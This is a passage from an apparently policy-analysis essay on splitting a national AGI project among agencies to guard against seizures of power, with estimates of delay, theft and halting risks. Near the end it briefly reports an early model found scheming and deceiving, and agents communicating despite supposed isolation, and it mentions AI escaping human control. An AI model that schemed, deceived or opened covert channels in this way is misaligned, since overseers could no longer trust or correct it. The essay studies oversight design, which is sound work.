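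Anthropic's refusal also did little to limit what the government could do with other companies' AI, and a president needs only one willing supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Trump issued the order.

The courts protected Anthropic better than its contract did. The company sued on 9 March, and the California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. The Washington court took 200 days from filing to decision. This is fast for litigation, but a seizure of power that used advanced AI could be over much sooner, and a president carrying out a self-coup might not obey the judgment.

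### Delay, leaks and refusal

Defenders of dividing a project among agencies can reply that a president has less control than his formal authority suggests. Officials can work slowly, tell journalists or Congress what is happening, or refuse outright. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, and his deputy also refused. The third official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon from office within ten months.

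Refusal works better when many people do it together. In January 2021, senior Justice Department officials warned Trump that they would resign if he appointed an acting attorney general who would pursue his claims of election fraud, and he backed down. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within three hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

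This is good evidence that obedience is not automatic, even when everyone involved answers to one president. The response to Trump's order against Anthropic is less encouraging. The California court listed steps that about a dozen agencies took within roughly a week, many within days. The agencies included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress set up to have some independence. Still, officials lose little by dropping a supplier and may have thought it was lawful, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they would help to cancel an election.

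*Slaughter* might make refusal riskier. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, noted in the ABA Journal that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and made no exception for the rules that protect ordinary civil servants from political dismissal. Other Supreme Court precedents still protect these employees.

AI staffing would weaken all three kinds of resistance. Leaks would be less likely because fewer people would know about an unlawful plan. If 1,000 people know and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that someone does is 63 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance falls to 5 per cent. AI systems that companies train to finish tasks quickly are also less likely to work slowly. Threats to resign would carry less weight because AI could continue the work after people left.

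AI systems could also resist if developers trained them to refuse unlawful orders, and they might keep records that a court or inspector could read later. But a president can replace a model more easily than a department full of people. On the day of Trump's order, the agency that manages federal personnel blocked its staff from using Claude. The Pentagon, where Claude was part of classified systems, gave itself six months to stop using it. A model that refused an unlawful order there might delay it, unless the president had already arranged a more obedient replacement.

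## The cost of division in competence

Dividing a national AGI project between two agencies would slow it down, because they would have to split computers and researchers between them even if everyone involved trusted each other. Most of the harm that coup-proofing did to armies came from rulers' distrust of their officers. A government could avoid that, so division would probably not harm an AGI project in the same way.

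### Which harms would carry over from armies

Applying Talmadge's findings on promotion, training, command and information to AI research is an inference, and delay does less harm in research than in battle, where a battalion may lose because its orders arrive an hour late. A research team that waits an hour is usually set back by only an hour.

Bad promotions would come from distrust, since having two agencies does not force either to choose worse managers. A president who feared the project's director enough to create a rival agency might well appoint someone loyal who could not tell good research from bad, just as rulers who build counterweights often weaken the army too. Division itself has one small effect on appointments, because two agencies need two of every senior specialist and the second-best candidate may be much weaker than the best.

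Soldiers train through realistic exercises. The nearest equivalent for AI researchers is running large experiments, which teach them what works at scale. A suspicious government might ration access to the strongest models or require approval for every large experiment, much as rulers restrict live firing. That harm would again come from distrust. But splitting the work between two rival projects would also leave each with fewer machines for experiments, even if the government trusted both.

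The effect on command depends on the arrangement. Rival projects can each have one director with full authority over the research, so they can avoid the conflicting orders that hampered coup-proofed armies, although they may coordinate badly with each other. Joint authorisation causes some delay by design, and more if the agencies don't understand what they are approving. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) quotes a Japanese general who supervised wartime research on a uranium bomb. When told that the bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium, he asked why they couldn't use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive instead. An agency that shares authorisation over an AGI project would need enough experts of its own to avoid such misunderstandings.

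Distrust and separation both reduce how much information people share. Members of a team with informers in it learn to hide bad results. Separate agencies also share less simply because they are separate, though a government can decide how much they must tell each other.

### How far half the computing power sets a project back

Suppose that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows g-fold each year, and that a government gives each of two projects half of what a single project would have had. Each can then do what the single project could have done at the time when it had half as much. If that time was t years ago, g multiplied by itself t times equals 2, so

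t = ln 2/ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 4, each project is half a year behind.

The current figure is slightly higher. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. At that rate, the delay is ln 2/ln 5 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth, so the delay could be between 4.6 and 6 months.

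With n equal projects, the delay becomes ln n/ln g. The table shows how many months each project would be behind a single project with all the machines.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Two projects | Three projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 | 14.4 | 21.1 |
| 4-fold | 6.0 | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| 5-fold | 5.2 | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 | 7.4 | 10.8 |

Growth may well slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world total, but Epoch AI points out that once the top companies hold a much larger share of the world's chips, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing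 replaced that source of growth, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and having half the computing power would mean a delay of 6.5 months.

Slower growth therefore makes division look worse when the delay is measured in months. Each divided project still has half the machines a single project would have, so its relative weakness is unchanged, but the single project would have held its lead for longer.

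The formula wrongly assumes that computing power alone sets the pace, so it may overstate or understate the delay. If both agencies shared algorithmic improvements that doubled each machine's effectiveness every year, effective computing power would grow tenfold a year and the delay would shrink to 3.6 months. If each agency kept its discoveries secret, it would have fewer ideas as well as fewer machines, and the delay could be much longer than the table suggests. Management also affects the pace. A badly run project with every chip in the country could progress more slowly than a well-run project with half of them, and nobody would have a competitor to compare it with.

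A government could reduce the delay, at a mostly financial cost, by buying more machines for the second project instead of taking them from the first. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies do not use much of the world's AI computing power, so there are chips to buy or requisition. The two agencies could also pool their machines for the largest training run and each take a copy of the model. That would remove most of the delay, but any loyalty hidden in the model would be in both copies.

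Joint authorisation and a separate inspector leave the machines in one project, so this particular delay does not arise.

### Waiting for several agencies to agree

Joint authorisation costs time in a different way, and the voting rule has a large effect on how much. Suppose five agencies each take ten days on average to approve a request, and that an agency which has not yet answered is equally likely to answer on any given day. If they all start at once and all must agree, the average wait is

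10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 22.8 days

If any three approvals are enough, the average wait is 10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), or 7.8 days. This is shorter than the ten days one agency would take, because the project does not have to wait for the slowest agencies. If the agencies consider the request one after another, the average wait for all five rises to 50 days.

The checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would require at least four such decisions for each new model. If work stopped for each of four decisions, the total delay would be about 31 days under the three-agency rule, 91 days if all five had to agree, and 200 days if they took turns. Taking turns would cause a longer delay than splitting the computing power in half.

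These times are invented, and real agencies would tend to slow down at the same time, during a crisis or a change of government. Work also need not stop while officials deliberate. Still, the example suggests that joint authorisation could delay each model by only a few weeks if the government set a quorum and had the agencies work in parallel. Most of the delay would come from requiring more than three approvals, which added little protection in the earlier example with a shared failure.

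### Scarce staff, repeated work and secrecy

Researchers are harder to divide than machines. Half of a data centre can still train a smaller model, but a specialist whom both agencies need can work for only one of them, or badly for both. The shortage of specialists could ease as AI does more of the research, since each agency can run as many copies of a model as its machines can support. Computing power would then be the scarcer resource, and the delay formula would describe the losses from division better than it does now.

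If two agencies ran the same number of experiments and each spent 40 per cent of them on the same questions, sharing the results could eliminate a fifth of the total. But an answer is more reliable when two teams reach it separately, so a government would want to keep some of the overlap.

Secrecy between agencies is more plainly harmful. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), an Office of the Secretary of Defense study of how the main powers developed radar and atomic weapons in the Second World War, gives several examples. The German navy never told the air force about its excellent early-warning radar. When the air force found out, the navy tried to disrupt the air force's dealings with the manufacturer. Some German ships could not repair their radar sets because the navy banned the manuals from ships to preserve secrecy. Japan's army and navy developed separate radars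 that were sometimes incompatible.

The study concludes that large technical efforts benefit from central direction. Radar is fairly good evidence for this, because Germany began the war with better prototypes than Britain and then lost its lead. But rivalry was only part of the reason, because Britain also had scientists and officers who worked closely together, leaders who supported the work, and a plan for getting radar warnings to its fighter aircraft.

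### Japan's two atomic bomb projects

Japan is the clearest historical case of a state dividing a major weapons project between rival services. In April 1941 the Imperial Army authorised the physicist Yoshio Nishina to study an atomic bomb at Riken, a research institute near Tokyo. The navy began its own inquiry late that year and recruited Nishina as well. Nishina proposed combining the work under the army's aeronautics department, but the navy refused to give up its programme.

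The navy's committee met from July 1942 to March 1943 and decided that no country was likely to finish a bomb during the war. Another part of the navy nevertheless backed F-Go, a project at Kyoto Imperial University that had seven senior scientists and a few assistants. It initially received less than $80,000. Just two scientists did most of the work on the army's project, Ni-Go, until ten recent graduates joined them in March 1944.

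Both projects tried to separate uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, from ordinary uranium. Nishina's team built a separator that relied on heat, and found in February 1945 that it had not worked. An air raid destroyed the building in April. The Kyoto team tried to design a centrifuge, but Japan could not make one even half as fast as the team needed. The team held its last formal meeting on 21 July 1945, five days after the United States tested its first atomic bomb.

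By the summer of 1944 both services could see they were making little progress, and they began to discuss coordination. They took nearly a year to reach a tentative agreement. The Office of the Secretary of Defense calls the separate projects a significant waste of scarce resources, since Japan had few people qualified to do the work.

Division made a hopeless effort somewhat worse, but it did not cause the failure. In the spring of 1943 Nishina had little more than two pounds of uranium oxide. Japanese scientists calculated that a serious project would take a tenth of the country's electricity and half of its copper. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History names uranium supply and the project's low priority with the military as the main obstacles. Merging the two teams would have produced a group of perhaps 25 people with the same uranium shortage. It would also have removed little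 duplication, because the teams were already trying different separation methods.

Germany's bomb effort also failed, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes mainly to a lack of resources and of support from the country's leaders. The Japanese case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to merge two agencies later than of how much their separation harms their work. A government that expects to need cooperation between its AI agencies would be wise to require it when founding them.

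### Livermore and Los Alamos

American nuclear weapons design went much better under division. Los Alamos had built the first atomic bombs and was the country's only weapons design laboratory until September 1952, when a second opened at Livermore, California. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker 1993) reports that Livermore started with 123 staff, about 50 of them still at Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000.

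Livermore could start cheaply because the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded both laboratories, already had a site there for a particle accelerator. The accelerator failed, but Ernest Lawrence, the physicist behind it, thought it had saved the new laboratory at least a year. Livermore also had young physicists who had done well on an experiment for the 1951 nuclear tests. Two prominent opponents of a second laboratory, J. Robert Oppenheimer and the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, later said that these people and facilities had helped change their minds.

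Livermore's inexperienced designers tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over, and their first tests, in 1953 and 1954, produced much smaller explosions than they expected. The laboratory kept growing anyway, and by 1954 it had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million.

Livermore then began to succeed. In 1956 Edward Teller, one of its founders, told a naval conference that within five years the laboratory could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine-launched missile, which would have to be less than a tenth of the size of any existing weapon of that power. The navy deployed Livermore's warhead on its Polaris missiles in 1960 (Bartman 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*). Bartman writes for Los Alamos and mostly quotes Livermore staff, so the article's favourable view of the rivalry comes from people with an interest in keeping both laboratories.

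A more detached assessment, the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), supports part of it. The report concludes that Cold War design competitions produced innovations that show the value of having independent teams work on the same problem in different ways. Since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, scientists at each laboratory have reviewed the other's work in far more depth. The laboratories keep their simulation programs separate so that they can compare results.

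Competition without review worked less well. In a later contest to design a replacement warhead, both teams produced innovative designs, but their experts had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before presenting the final versions to officials. The National Academies found that this lack of criticism reduced the contest's value, and that the way the government ran the contest caused deep resentment at the laboratories.

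It is hard to say how much of Livermore's success came from rivalry, because the government also spent much more money and hired many more people. Los Alamos might have designed a Polaris warhead with the same resources. Rivalry at least helps explain why Livermore tried different designs. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, attributes their strategies partly to congressional support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. The case is therefore better evidence for having two teams that approach a problem differently than for running two copies of one project.

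Livermore was not a counterweight to Los Alamos, because both laboratories worked for the same commission and neither commanded the weapons it designed. Their history shows that duplication can improve technical work, but not whether the improvement would survive if each laboratory also had to be ready to resist the other. AI agencies might let their scientists review each other's research while keeping their commands and computer systems separate, but security officials would probably object to each new exchange.

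A second AI agency might also have less time to learn than Livermore, which spent about two years on designs that failed. At the current rate of growth, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs would increase 25-fold in that time. An agency formed around an existing company's staff and machines would have a much better chance of keeping up than one that started without either.

### Foreign rivals

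The case against accepting any delay is that another country might build AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that superintelligence could give whoever builds and controls it an unmatched strategic advantage. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the US president, recommends trying to beat China to AGI through "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project.

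A few months would not usually decide a contest between great powers, but they might if AI progress became extremely fast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* calls it speculative but plausible that the first project to build AGI could then determine what happened next, for instance by sabotaging its competitors or taking control of resources in space. If so, losing the race could be as final as a coup, without the time to adapt that most wars allow.

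The danger of the delay depends on the lead a country already has. Suppose growth is fivefold a year and the United States could give a single project ten times the computing power of its strongest foreign rival. By the same formula, the project would be about 17 months ahead, and splitting it in two would leave each half 12 months ahead. If the single project had only twice the rival's computing power, splitting it would eliminate its 5.2-month lead. These figures again count only computing power, and theft could erase a lead of any size.

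Some slowness is probably acceptable. A government that plans to use some of its lead for caution could consider using some to prevent a seizure of power. Merging everything into one project also might not speed up the work much. Forethought is unsure whether the gain from pooling American computing power would outweigh whatever else might slow a central project, or how much China would speed up in response. If China did speed up, a faster American project might not end up with a larger lead.

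The comparison also depends on the starting point. American computing power is already split among several companies, so a government that combined their machines into two agencies could give each agency more computing power than any one company has today. Two agencies would be slower than one, but they might be faster than today's separate companies.

An article in Lawfare argues that the United States needs to lead in a wide range of uses of AI rather than win a single race, and that a secretive central project would damage public trust. On this view, a five-month delay in the largest training runs matters less than how widely and how well the country uses its models, and two agencies together would still have all the chips for running them. The argument is persuasive for uses such as logistics or medicine. It is weaker if the ability to do AI research speeds up progress in every other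 use of AI, because the country that had it first could then pull ahead in all of them.

The size of the lead should therefore affect which arrangement a government chooses. With a lead of more than a year, it could run two rival projects, though five would use up 12 months of that lead. With a lead of only a few months, it would do better to keep the machines together, require a quorum of agencies to approve key decisions, and fund a small independent team to review the work.

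## The effect of division on safety

Dividing an AGI project among agencies can make its AI less safe as well as slower to build. Safety here means protection against theft of the AI, accidents, and loss of control over it. Each added agency is another place where these can happen, but it also brings in more people who might find faults and stop the work.

### Theft

Under rival projects, each agency holds a complete set of model weights, and a thief needs only one set. If each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft from n sites is

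1 − 0.95ⁿ

The yearly chance of at least one theft comes to 5 per cent for one site, 14 per cent for three and 23 per cent for five. Over five years, it comes to 23 per cent for one site and 54 per cent for three. To get the yearly risk for three sites back down to 5 per cent, a government would have to cut the risk at each site to 1.7 per cent.

Real sites would share weaknesses. If all three used the same flawed software, a spy who found the flaw could steal from all of them, but in a year when nobody found it they would all be safe. Shared flaws therefore make the chance of at least one theft lower than the 14 per cent for independent sites. But security specialists are scarce, and spreading them over three sites may make each site easier to steal from. The theft of an old model from an agency that has fallen behind would also do less damage than the theft of the best one.

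Joint authorisation needs no extra copies of the model, so it does not multiply the risk. Splitting the decryption key also makes a stolen file useless on its own, although a thief could still steal the model while it is running.

The thief may well work at the site. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A common defence is to require two people for any sensitive task, but criminals can coerce both. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together, and in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and stole £26 million. Sharing the keys among agencies helps because key-holders in different agencies and cities would be harder to coerce at the same moment than two colleagues at one bank.

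### How extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire (Sagan 2004, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*). Extracts from his article in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three dangers: shared failures, guards who rely on each other, and people who take greater risks because they feel well protected.

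Sagan illustrates shared failure with jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures disable all the other engines. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a flight and that the aircraft can land with only one working. The chance of a crash is then 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three. Boeing used an analysis like this when it decided that two engines would be safer than three or more on its 777.

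A rival AI project might help to contain a failure at the first project, but if its own AI escaped human control, the harm would spread beyond the agency running it. The larger the share of failures that would be catastrophic for everyone, the fewer projects a government should run. An inspector without a powerful AI of its own adds much less risk of such a failure.

Guards can also be the attackers. In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials increased security at the home of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. That October, two of her Sikh bodyguards, a long-serving favourite and a recent recruit, killed her. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. An agency that joined an AGI project to protect it would bring in its own staff and AI systems, any of which might be disloyal. Arms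 Control Wonk (2009) applied Sagan's argument to the possibility of Pakistan setting up a second nuclear arsenal outside its normal depots. A backup set of weights in another ministry would raise a similar concern.

Guards who know about each other may also try less hard. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, though they may simply all have trusted the same faulty design.

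The same could happen if several agencies tested one model. Suppose a careful tester has a 50 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw. Three working separately would together have an 88 per cent chance. But if each relied on the others and its own chance fell to 20 per cent, their combined chance would be 49 per cent, slightly worse than that of one careful tester alone. A government could reduce this danger by making each agency responsible for particular tests and by not telling it what the others had found until it had finished.

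Sagan's example of greater risk-taking is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, feared that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. The company's four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first. The cold disabled both seals. This explanation is disputed. Many people blame pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames procedures that had led NASA to accept abnormal risks.

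An AI agency might make the same mistake by deploying a poorly tested model because it assumed another agency could contain it. If both agencies' defences depended on the same flawed software, they would fail together. Norman adds that dedicated workers get round safety measures that stop them doing their jobs, for instance by propping open locked doors. Researchers who had to wait weeks for five approvals might similarly run an experiment under an old permission, or describe a large change as a small one.

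Nobody has measured the size of these dangers well. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, points out that Sagan's results depend heavily on assumed numbers. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering effectiveness by 15 per cent or 5 per cent of its current value with each extra guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

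| Guards | 15 points less per extra guard | 15 per cent less | 5 per cent less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard is worth adding under all three assumptions, but whether a sixth is worth adding depends on the assumption. Bunn also gives reasons why each guard might do better in a larger force. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task.

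Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's argument on a computer and found that adding guards could make a site less secure, because disloyal ones could infiltrate the force. The problem was worse when guards relied on each other, but greater risk-taking was not enough to cause it. The result arose partly because the simulation kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their numbers grew. A government that added AI agencies would therefore need to expand its vetting and supervision at the same rate.

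Bunn recommends settling the question with exercises where mock attackers try to break into a site. Similar exercises would work for AI agencies. A test team could try to steal a harmless file that looked like model weights, or plant a flaw in a model and see which agency found it. Guards usually know when an exercise is under way, so tests the agencies did not expect would be the most informative.

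### Racing between agencies

Rival projects might cut their testing to stay ahead of each other. In a hypothetical case, skipping three months of tests raises an agency's chance of being first by 30 percentage points and its chance of a serious accident by 5 points. Being first is worth 10 to the agency in budget and prestige, and it would lose 20 in an accident. Skipping the tests therefore brings an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of 1, so the agency does better by skipping them.

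The country does much worse when an agency skips the tests. If the accident would do 200 units of harm to everyone combined, the expected harm is 10 units, and the public gains little from one of its agencies beating the other. If both agencies skip the tests, neither gets ahead and the country takes the extra risk twice.

Unlike rival countries, two agencies of one government have a common superior who could stop this. A president or minister could require both to run the same tests, and stop rewarding whichever finished first. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report on their models at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. In Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 comparison of company policies, OpenAI's called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every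 fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, these rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. If each agency chose its own interval, the one that tested least often could save the most time.

But a common superior may not know how thorough the tests are, since both agencies have reason to report no problems. Having the same superior also doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the German navy's secrecy about its radar showed. The superior may also be the one in a hurry, especially if a foreign rival seems close, and anyone who can order tests can usually waive them.

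Close supervision also conflicts with counterbalancing, because a minister with enough control to prevent a race could also order both agencies to stand aside during a seizure. It would be better to put the testing rules in law and have a body outside both agencies check compliance, while leaving each agency with its own command. Under joint authorisation there is only one project, so agencies in the same government don't race each other, although the pressure from foreign rivals remains.

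### The power to halt

Agencies that share control of an AI need a rule for stopping it in an emergency. Suppose there are five of them, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency in time. Each also has a 5 per cent chance in any month of calling for a halt by mistake. The table compares three rules.

| Agencies needed for a halt | Chance of halting in a real emergency | Chance of a mistaken halt in a month |
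|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.1% |
| All 5 | 8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five to agree is dangerous, because a single agency that misses the problem keeps the AI running. The choice between letting any one agency halt the project and requiring three to agree depends on how bad an emergency would be compared with a mistaken halt. With a 1 per cent chance of a real emergency each month, the one-agency rule is better if missing the emergency would do more than about 73 times as much harm as a mistaken halt. If a mistaken halt wastes a week, that threshold is about 17 months of lost work, and losing control of an AGI would be far worse.

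The safest rule for deployment is to require all five agencies to approve a new model. Any agency that recognises a danger can then block the model, so the project again has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the mistake. The chance falls to 91 per cent if four approvals are enough, and to 68 per cent if three are. Requiring a fourth or fifth approval added little protection against a seizure in the earlier example, but it is more useful against accidents, provided that each agency tests the model itself and they do not all miss the same faults. A government worried mainly about accidents might therefore accept the delays of requiring four or five approvals.

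An agency that can halt the AI alone could still gain too much power by repeatedly using halts to get its way. One remedy is to let a single agency stop the AI for a few days, but require more votes to extend the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly proposes pauses that need increasingly senior approval. The AI should not restart automatically if the agencies have yet to find out what went wrong, so the law would have to specify who decides whether they have.

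Agencies might also hold back from ordering a halt because each expects another to do it and take the blame. If this cut each agency's chance of ordering a halt in a real emergency from 60 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 99 to 67 per cent. The government could make one agency responsible for deciding on every warning, while still letting the others halt the project.

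If two agencies run rival projects and either can switch off the other's AI, someone who captures one agency can disable its counterweight before using the captured AI to seize power. If neither can, an agency that sees the other losing control of its AI can object but not intervene. A reasonable compromise would let each agency stop the other's training runs and new deployments, but not the systems the other uses to defend itself. Neither agency could then stop the other's defensive systems if they went wrong. An inspector with the power to halt both projects could, but would need strong protection against capture.

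Any halting rule also depends on warnings arriving in time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA report. For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting researchers raise objections through a representative who keeps their names secret, and requiring the project to resolve each objection instead of merely recording it.

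### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Separating the people who judge an AI's safety from those who build it could remove a conflict of interest. The United States did this with nuclear power in 1974. Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety. By the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules were too weak, and eventually supporters of nuclear power also wanted the two jobs separated, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*.

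President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the commission in October 1974. The following January the NRC took over regulation. A new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the split, reports that both the NRC and the department survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

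The first big test came on 28 March 1979, when an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes.

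Some of the failures were in inspection. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's principal inspector had completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment. Two valves also missed the full safety review because the NRC classed neither as safety-related. It left out a relief valve because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and it left out the second valve because the relief valve was in front of it. In the accident, the relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped.

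Warnings also moved too slowly inside the NRC. In September 1977, operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, shut off emergency cooling when they should have left it on. An NRC inspector raised the matter in 1978 but got no action for about five months. The inspector then went directly to two commissioners, who took it seriously. That meeting took place one week before operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake.

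The accident shows that a regulator can be legally separate from the promoter and still share much of its outlook. It does not prove that the split was useless, since nobody knows how the old commission would have handled the same plants. The NRC later put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and accidents that start with small equipment failures. In 2014 it wrote that the separation had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" of the industry, but it was judging itself. In 2025 it adopted a mission statement that includes protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

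The wording comes from the NRC's summary of its first 50 years. It may reflect only a wish for faster licensing, but a regulator can also drift back towards promoting the industry it oversees.

An AGI inspector would face a more severe version of a problem the NRC had. Companies did not have to submit complete plans until they applied for a licence to operate a plant, by which time they had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The President's Commission thought this could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes. An inspector who first saw an AGI model after an expensive training run would be under similar pressure to approve it, so inspection should start before training.

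### Several approaches and outside tests

Division can also help researchers find ways to keep AI from becoming misaligned. Nobody yet knows which methods will work for very capable systems. If three approaches each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, trying all of them would give a 66 per cent chance that at least one worked. Even if splitting the staff halved each approach's chance to 15 per cent, the combined chance would be 39 per cent, still higher than the 30 per cent from putting all the staff on one approach.

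This benefit does not require separate agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a single project give each approach its own team, have the teams meet regularly, and merge them if one approach looks especially promising. Separate agencies would mainly help if one director wanted to abandon an approach too early. They could also review each other's work, as Livermore and Los Alamos do. Even so, all the approaches might fail for the same reason.

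Outside testers can find serious faults in frontier models before release. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised against releasing it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further, which it believed largely fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version. But Apollo could only give advice, and Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, decided whether the fix was good enough.

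Rival developers can test each other too. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Two AI agencies could test each other's models in the same way. However, OpenAI and Anthropic published their results voluntarily, whereas agencies competing for a budget might exaggerate each other's faults or agree to overlook them.

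Neither exercise shows how well outsiders could inspect a secret national project. The two companies tested models that were already public, and METR reported on the communication between OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents only after it had happened. To catch such behaviour earlier, an inspector would need access to models during training and internal use, along with records of what the AI systems had done. The inspector would also need funding that the project could not cut. The auditors that AI companies are now hiring do not have such secure funding.
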